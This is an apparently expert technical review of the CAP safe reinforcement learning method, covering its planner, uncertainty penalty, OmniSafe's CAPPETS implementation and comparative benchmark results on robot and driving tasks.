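An episode lasts 1,000 steps, but a plan covers only 30. The CAP paper's pseudocode compares the plan's cost directly with the cost limit C, which cannot work for its running robot, HalfCheetah. The robot's cost is its speed, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the limit is 152. Over a long episode, this allows an average speed of about 1.5. Over 30 steps, the discount weights add up to only 26, so the same limit would allow an average speed of 5.8, almost twice that of a robot trained without a limit. The limit clearly restrains CAP's robot in the experiments, so the planner must rescale either the plan's cost or the limit.

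The planner code in OmniSafe (2023), whose version of CAP is called CAPPETS, adds up the penalized cost of a plan with H steps, averages it over the simulated paths, multiplies by 1000/H (about 33 when H = 30), and compares the result with the limit for the episode. This assumes that the rest of the episode will go like the next few steps, and it turns the episode limit into a limit on the average cost per step. The code does not subtract the cost so far from the limit, so an agent that has incurred no cost for 900 steps gets no extra allowance for the last 100. SOOPER, by contrast, counts the cost already incurred before each action.

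### The image version

To plan from images, Ma and colleagues build on PlaNet, which compresses each image into a hidden state and predicts how that state will change. They test on Car-Racing, a driving game seen from above. Each step with a skidding wheel adds a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0. In each of ten rounds, the planner samples 1,000 plans of 12 actions and keeps 100. Each action lasts two steps of the game.

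PlaNet has a single transition model and gives no uncertainty estimate, so CAP trains five more networks on different resamples of the data. Each network predicts the next value of the hidden state's random part from the deterministic part, and CAP computes u from the variance of their mean predictions. This variance is tiny, so CAP multiplies it by a constant to bring u to the same scale as in the other version. The constant is 10,000 in the paper's text but 100,000 in its list of settings. This discrepancy matters for reproducing the results because a tenfold error in u has the same effect as a tenfold error in κ.

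Because the cost is either 0 or 1, the cost network outputs a logit z, which is positive when a skid is more likely than not. The paper gives the penalized cost as 1 if z + u > 0 and 0 otherwise, without κ. This must be a misprint, since the Car-Racing results change with κ. With κ restored, the condition is z + κu > 0, so the penalty lowers the skid probability at which the planner assigns a cost of 1. This threshold is 50% at κu = 0, where a step with a 40% chance of a skid has a cost of 0, and about 12% at κu = 2. If κu is large everywhere, every step of every plan has a cost of 1, and the planner can no longer rank plans by safety.

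With a cost limit of 0, the update can only raise κ or leave it unchanged, because costs are never negative and so J_c − C is never negative. In Car-Racing, CAP's adaptive penalty therefore only becomes stricter, though slowly, because κ can rise by only about 2 in 200 episodes with a learning rate of 0.01.

### Noise or lack of data

Ma and colleagues derive CAP's penalty from epistemic uncertainty, but in CAP-PETS u is the noise that the networks predict, which is aleatoric. Suppose a robot has walked over loose gravel thousands of times, and all five networks correctly predict a standard deviation of 0.3. On ice, where the robot has never been, they predict very different outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. In one dimension, u would be 0.3 on gravel and 0.05 on ice, so the penalty would be larger on the surface the robot knows well. The image version avoids this problem because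 its estimate measures disagreement between the networks, although five networks can also agree on a wrong prediction.

The predicted noise can also reflect a lack of data, because networks often predict large errors where they fit the data poorly. The maximum over five networks is large if any one of them does this. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this maximum as capturing both uncertainty from noise and uncertainty from a lack of data.

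The most useful test of CAP's uncertainty estimate comes from offline reinforcement learning, where Yu and colleagues' MOPO uses the same estimate to penalize reward. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured how well several estimates correlate with the model's actual error in predicting the next state. In one experiment, they trained models on one dataset and tested them on data collected by other policies in the same environment. In the other, they took policies that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes and replayed the actions from their simulated runs in the real simulator. The table shows the rank correlation first and the linear correlation second.

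| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (as in CAP-PETS) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble standard deviation (both combined) | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |

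CAP-PETS's estimate ranks errors almost as well as the others, but its linear correlation with the error is clearly lower. The linear correlation probably matters more for CAP, because the planner adds κu to the cost and u should therefore grow in proportion to the error. The estimate is a maximum over the networks, and a larger set is more likely to include an extreme value. The estimate thus changes markedly with the number of networks, so a κ that suits five may be wrong for ten.

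All of these environments are deterministic, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. With no real noise to predict, the networks' standard deviations can reflect only the networks' own errors, so the experiments provide little evidence about the gravel problem. The same is true of CAP's results on HalfCheetah, whose simulator is also deterministic.

The adaptive κ can partly make up for a noisy estimate. If noise adds a constant amount to u everywhere, the agent's costs will stay below the limit and κ will fall until they approach it. But the lower κ also reduces the penalty in states that the agent has never visited, where it needs the penalty most.

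Lu and colleagues provide some support for adjusting the weight. When they tuned their method separately for 12 offline tasks, the best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, though the uncertainty estimate and other settings also varied. They also tested automatic weight adjustment combined with longer simulations and the ensemble standard deviation. With the same settings for every task, this combination earned 43% more reward than MOPO with settings tuned for each environment. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the automatic weight.

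### OmniSafe's CAPPETS

OmniSafe reuses its Lagrange multiplier class for κ, updating the value once per training epoch from the average episode cost and passing it to the planner. The class defines the loss as −λ(J_c − C), takes one step with the user's chosen optimizer, and resets negative values of λ to zero. With plain gradient descent, this is exactly CAP's printed rule. The class also allows an upper bound, which would stop κ from growing without limit when the model is wrong but u is zero.

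Reusing the class makes sense, but it has led to a misleading description in OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms*, which says the multiplier in CAPPETS trades off cost against reward. The planner code multiplies it by the largest norm of the predicted standard deviations and adds the result to the cost, as in CAP. However, CAPPETS computes costs with a function that the environment supplies, whereas Ma and colleagues train a network for this in CAP-PETS.

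The rescaling in OmniSafe makes the penalty very strong when the cost limit is low. OmniSafe's benchmark uses a limit of 1 per episode, so the predicted cost plus κu must average no more than 0.001 per step. If u is 0.1, any κ above 0.01 makes a plan infeasible even if its predicted cost is zero. The planner then selects the plans with the lowest penalized cost and ignores reward.

The planner code from 2023 also assigns penalties to the wrong plans. It computes one penalty for each group of simulated paths, repeats each value once per network, and reshapes the list in an order that does not match the list of costs. With 500 plans and five networks, plan 7 (counting from zero) gets the average penalty of plans 1, 101, 201, 301 and 401. A higher κ still raises the cost of plans in general, so it works much like a lower cost limit, but it does little to steer the agent away from plans with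 uncertain outcomes.

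## What the experiments show

Ma and colleagues tested CAP in random gridworlds, on a simulated running robot and in a driving game. Violations were rare in the first two tests but common in the third. Two other groups later tried CAP on new tasks, with mixed results.

### One hundred gridworlds

The gridworld agent uses the adjustable penalty κ/√n because the proven penalty would have left it without a solution. Ma and colleagues drew the chances of reward and cost at random for each of 100 worlds. In each world, they trained CAP for 30 rounds of 500 samples and counted how many of the 30 intermediate policies exceeded the cost limit of 0.1. They did the same for versions with a fixed κ.

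| κ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Violations out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

Without a penalty, about a third of the policies exceeded the cost limit. CAP had no violations in any world, and its reward was only about 1% lower. The versions with a fixed penalty had more violations than CAP and lower reward. Their average cost is below the limit, so the violations must come from particular worlds where the fixed penalty weight κ was too small. At κ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the violation count is 2.48, more than three times the mean, which suggests that a few worlds account for most of the violations.

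The comparison with fixed values of κ is good evidence for choosing κ separately in each world, but weaker evidence for changing it during training. CAP searches for a suitable starting value in every world, whereas each fixed version uses one value in all 100 worlds. A version that kept CAP's starting value throughout training would have separated the two effects.

The count of zero also seems inconsistent with CAP's returns in the first round. Ma and colleagues note in the appendix that CAP's average return in that round is higher than the optimal policy's. The optimal policy has the highest return of any policy that stays within the limit, so CAP's first policy must have broken the limit in some worlds. The count therefore seems to leave out the first policy.

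The path of κ raises a similar problem. CAP raises κ only after a cost above the limit, so if every later policy had been feasible, κ could only have fallen, but it oscillated. A noisy cost estimate would explain this. With 500 samples the standard error is roughly 0.013, and CAP's average cost is only 0.002 below the limit, so a safe policy would often look unsafe. However, the paper implies that the gridworld agent uses its exact expected cost.

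### A running robot with a speed limit

HalfCheetah, the two-legged robot, earns reward for running forward, and its cost is its speed. Its cost limit of 152 is half the speed of an expert trained without a limit. Ma and colleagues compared CAP-PETS with three model-free methods: PPO (which ignores the cost), PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. FOCOPS finds the best policy that meets the limit and stays close to the current one, then fits its neural network to that policy.

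CAP trained for 100,000 steps and the other methods for a million. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the raw violation counts cover 100 episodes for CAP and 1,000 for the others. The last column of the table corrects for this. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes.

| Method | Episodes | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Violations | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 1.7% |
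| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 | 10.8% |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 | 20.3% |
| PPO | 1,000 | 2,791 | 297 | 378 | 37.8% |

CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's final return with a tenth of the data and violated the limit about a sixth as often per episode. FOCOPS had a higher return than either, but its final cost was over the limit. Methods that stay within the limit could not differ much in return, because reward and cost both depend on speed. A robot running steadily at the limit would get a return of about 1,520, minus a small amount for large joint movements.

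After 100,000 steps, the model-free methods had no violations, so they were safer than CAP over the same number of episodes, but only because they had not yet learned to run. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 670 and a cost of 98, the same as PPO, presumably because the multiplier has no effect while the cost is below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's 108 violations all came in the remaining 900 episodes, a rate of 12%.

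CAP learned to run much sooner, so it had many more chances to violate the limit early on. When Ma and colleagues removed the penalty, the same planner violated the limit in 80 of 100 episodes. The penalty therefore prevented nearly all the violations. The fast learning comes from planning in a learned model, which none of the outside methods in the comparison does. The penalty does not explain it, since the planner also reached a return of 1,588 in 100,000 steps without the penalty.

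The test does not show whether CAP would remain this safe over a million steps. CAP's final cost was 95% of the limit, and its update rule lowers κ whenever the cost is below the limit, so violations could become more frequent later.

### Driving from images

In Car-Racing, the agent sees 64 × 64 pixel images, and the track changes every episode. The cost limit is 0, so any skid is a violation. Early violations are almost unavoidable, since a car driven at random averages a cost of 159 per episode.

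| Method | Episodes | Return | Cost (limit 0) | Violations | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 | 47% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 | 51% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 | 10% |
| FOCOPS | 200 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 | 58% |

CAP violated the limit in nearly half of its episodes, and its average cost was still 0.4 by the end of training. Every skid adds at least 1 to an episode's cost, so at most about 40% of the last episodes included a skid. That is much better than random driving, but it does not meet the limit.

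PPO-Lagrangian had no further violations after its first 200 episodes because the car had learned to stand still. Its return was −3.2, lower than the 3.9 from random driving. Its low violation rate over 1,000 episodes therefore doesn't show that it learned to drive safely.

FOCOPS is the more useful comparison because it learned to drive. After 200 episodes, it had earned less than CAP and violated the limit almost twice as often. With five times the data, it reached a slightly higher return than CAP but incurred twice the cost. It violated the limit in 409 of its last 800 episodes (51%), close to CAP's overall rate. CAP's main advantage here is that it learns in fewer episodes.

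### Does adapting κ help?

Ma and colleagues also ran both neural versions with κ fixed at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Each cell below gives the return, then the number of violations, over 100 episodes of HalfCheetah and 200 of Car-Racing.

| κ | HalfCheetah | Car-Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 / 1.7 | 21.7 / 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 / 0 | 1.0 / 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 / 0 | 6.2 / 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 / 70.0 | 35.4 / 149.0 |
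| 0 | 1,588 / 80.0 | 26.9 / 184.0 |

Adapting κ raised the return in both tasks compared with fixing it at 1, but it also led to more violations. On HalfCheetah, where CAP starts with κ = 1, adaptation increased the return by a third and added fewer than two violations, which looks like a good trade unless only violations matter. According to the caption to the training curves, the adaptive version "incurs much fewer violations" than all fixed values, but this is not true of κ = 1.

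On Car-Racing, adaptive CAP had more than three times the return and the violations of CAP with κ fixed at 1. However, CAP starts this task at κ = 0.1, and with a cost limit of 0 it can only raise κ. Compared with keeping κ at 0.1, adaptation reduced violations from 149 to 93 but also lowered the return. Ma and colleagues argue that CAP's violations level off faster than those of any other version that learns to drive. This is fair if one excludes κ = 1, whose return of 6.2 is barely better than random. Fixing κ at 10 led to more violations than fixing it at 1, perhaps because the planner could no longer rank plans by safety.

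The fixed values of κ are a factor of ten apart, so the best constant may lie between those tested. On HalfCheetah, κ = 1 gave a final cost of 112 and κ = 0.1 a cost of 180, so a value in between would probably have come close to CAP's 144. The experiment shows that CAP can find a reasonable κ without a separate search, but not that a changing κ is better than a well-chosen constant.

Ma and colleagues do not state how many times they ran the neural experiments, and their tables give no error ranges for them. Every violation count for CAP and its fixed-κ versions ends in .0, .3 or .7, as an average of three runs would. To measure how reliable such small samples are, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained eight model-free methods 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 40% of the mean in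 each direction, and with five runs about 22%. If CAP's results vary as much, chance could easily explain the difference between CAP's 93 violations and PPO-Lagrangian's 101 on Car-Racing, but the difference between 1.7 and 80 violations on HalfCheetah is far too large to be chance.

### OmniSafe's navigation tasks

OmniSafe's benchmark tests CAPPETS on two tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. PointGoal uses a simple robot, and CarGoal uses a wheeled one. The cost limit is 1 per episode, and each method trains for a million steps. The benchmark script lists five random seeds. The table gives reward and cost at the end of training.

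| Method | CarGoal reward | CarGoal cost | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS (no cost limit) | 33.07 ± 1.33 | 61.20 ± 7.23 | 27.66 ± 0.07 | 49.16 ± 2.69 |
| CCEPETS (limit, no penalty) | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 |
| CAPPETS | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 |
| SafeLOOP | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |

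CCEPETS plans in the same way as CAPPETS but without the uncertainty penalty, so comparing the two shows the penalty's effect. The penalty brought the average cost below the limit on both tasks, but it also lowered the reward. On CarGoal, where CCEPETS was already almost exactly at the limit, the reward fell by 15%. On PointGoal it fell by 62%, and the spread across runs was nearly as large as the average reward, so some runs probably learned very little.

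SafeLOOP, which combines planning with a learned estimate of what happens after the plan ends, did better overall than CAPPETS. Its cost was lower on both tasks, and its reward was slightly lower on CarGoal but more than twice as high on PointGoal. Its results also varied much less from run to run.

These scores may understate CAP's performance if the benchmark used the 2023 planner code, which misplaced penalties and set a very strict cost limit on each plan. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found that an agent with a similar planner explored little and hardly improved when they set the allowed cost of a plan very low. When they raised it, violations increased steeply. A strict limit may have held CAPPETS back in the same way on PointGoal. The table also covers only the end of training, so it leaves out the violations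 during training that CAP is meant to prevent.

### Verifying safety from every starting state

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used CAP as a baseline on two driving tasks and three quadrotor drone tasks. They sampled ten million starting states and measured how often the agent stayed safe for a full 500-step episode. They also used a verification program to prove safety for all starting states, over as many steps as possible. Their own method, VSRL, trains controllers to pass this check.

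| Task | CAP safe for full episode | PPO-Lagrangian safe for full episode | Steps verified for all starts, CAP | Steps verified for all starts, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 99.9% | 99.9% | 7 | 80 |
| Vehicle avoidance | 89.5% | 87.8% | 13 | 50 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 99.5% | 83.4% | 3 | 50 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 99.2% | 99.7% | 8 | 50 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 59.2% | 81.2% | 4 | 15 |

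In simulation, CAP was clearly safer than PPO-Lagrangian on one task, clearly less safe on another, and about equal on the other three. CAP's worst task was the 3D drone, which has 12 state variables, twice as many as the 2D drone. Only one of the six baselines did worse there. So CAP's advantage over model-free methods on HalfCheetah does not extend to every robot.

CAP limits expected cost, which is averaged over starting states and episodes. If one start in a thousand leads to a crash with a cost of 1, the expected cost is 0.001, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. For the verified steps, Wu and colleagues require every start to be safe at every step, which CAP is not designed to ensure. A policy fails this test if even one starting region is unsafe. In lane following, the verifier could prove CAP safe for 80 steps from 99.5% of the starting regions, but for only 7 steps from all of them.

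The verifier can fail to prove that a safe agent is safe, because the region it computes to contain every state the agent could reach can be much too large. For the 2D drone with fixed obstacles, it could not prove CAP safe over 50 steps from any starting region, although 99.5% of the simulated starts were safe. VSRL had no failures in simulation on any task, but its reward in lane following was 214, compared with 357 for CAP.

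The verifier also needs a neural network that maps states to actions, which CAP-PETS doesn't have. The agent Wu and colleagues call CAP presumably combines the CAP penalty with a policy network, so its results may not apply to CAP-PETS.

### Recent benchmarks

CAP is still cited, for example in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), but comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly leave it out. Latyshev and colleagues compare their planning method, SPOWL, with the model-based methods SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2 and with several model-free ones. After five million steps, SPOWL reached a reward of 26.9 on PointGoal at a cost of 1.5, and 31.3 on CarGoal at a cost of 1.0. These rewards are well above those of CAPPETS, but SPOWL had five times as much training and its costs were higher. *CAPSULE* (2026) also takes uncertainty into account and includes HalfCheetah among its tests, but it compares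 its method with constrained policy-optimization methods rather than with CAP. It also trains its model on a million recorded transitions before learning begins, ten times the data CAP used in total.

The larger benchmarks mainly cover variants of PPO. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks with visual input, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier met the limits consistently and usually performed best, while the ordinary Lagrangian version fluctuated. The extra PID terms may be worth trying in CAP's update for κ too. However, Tomilin and colleagues found that across eight tasks at three difficulty levels, the PID version met the limit in 79% of cases, compared with 96% for the ordinary Lagrangian version.

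Both of CAP's constrained baselines did well in that benchmark. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method, though it rarely earned much reward, and FOCOPS earned the highest reward among safe methods in 6 of the 24 cases. But their ranking depends on tuning. On one task, changing a single PPO setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from about 30 to 81, more than FOCOPS earned. CAP's lead over these methods in 2022 may therefore depend partly on how well Ma and colleagues tuned them.

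Tomilin and colleagues leave model-based methods to future work. Their benchmark would be a poor fit for CAP, because it trains each agent for 500 million steps in a very fast simulator. Ma and colleagues report that each run takes about 10 hours on one graphics card. A HalfCheetah run has 100,000 steps, so 500 million steps at that rate would take more than five years. CAP's data efficiency matters most where each step is slow or dangerous, as on a real robot, but none of these tests of CAP used one.
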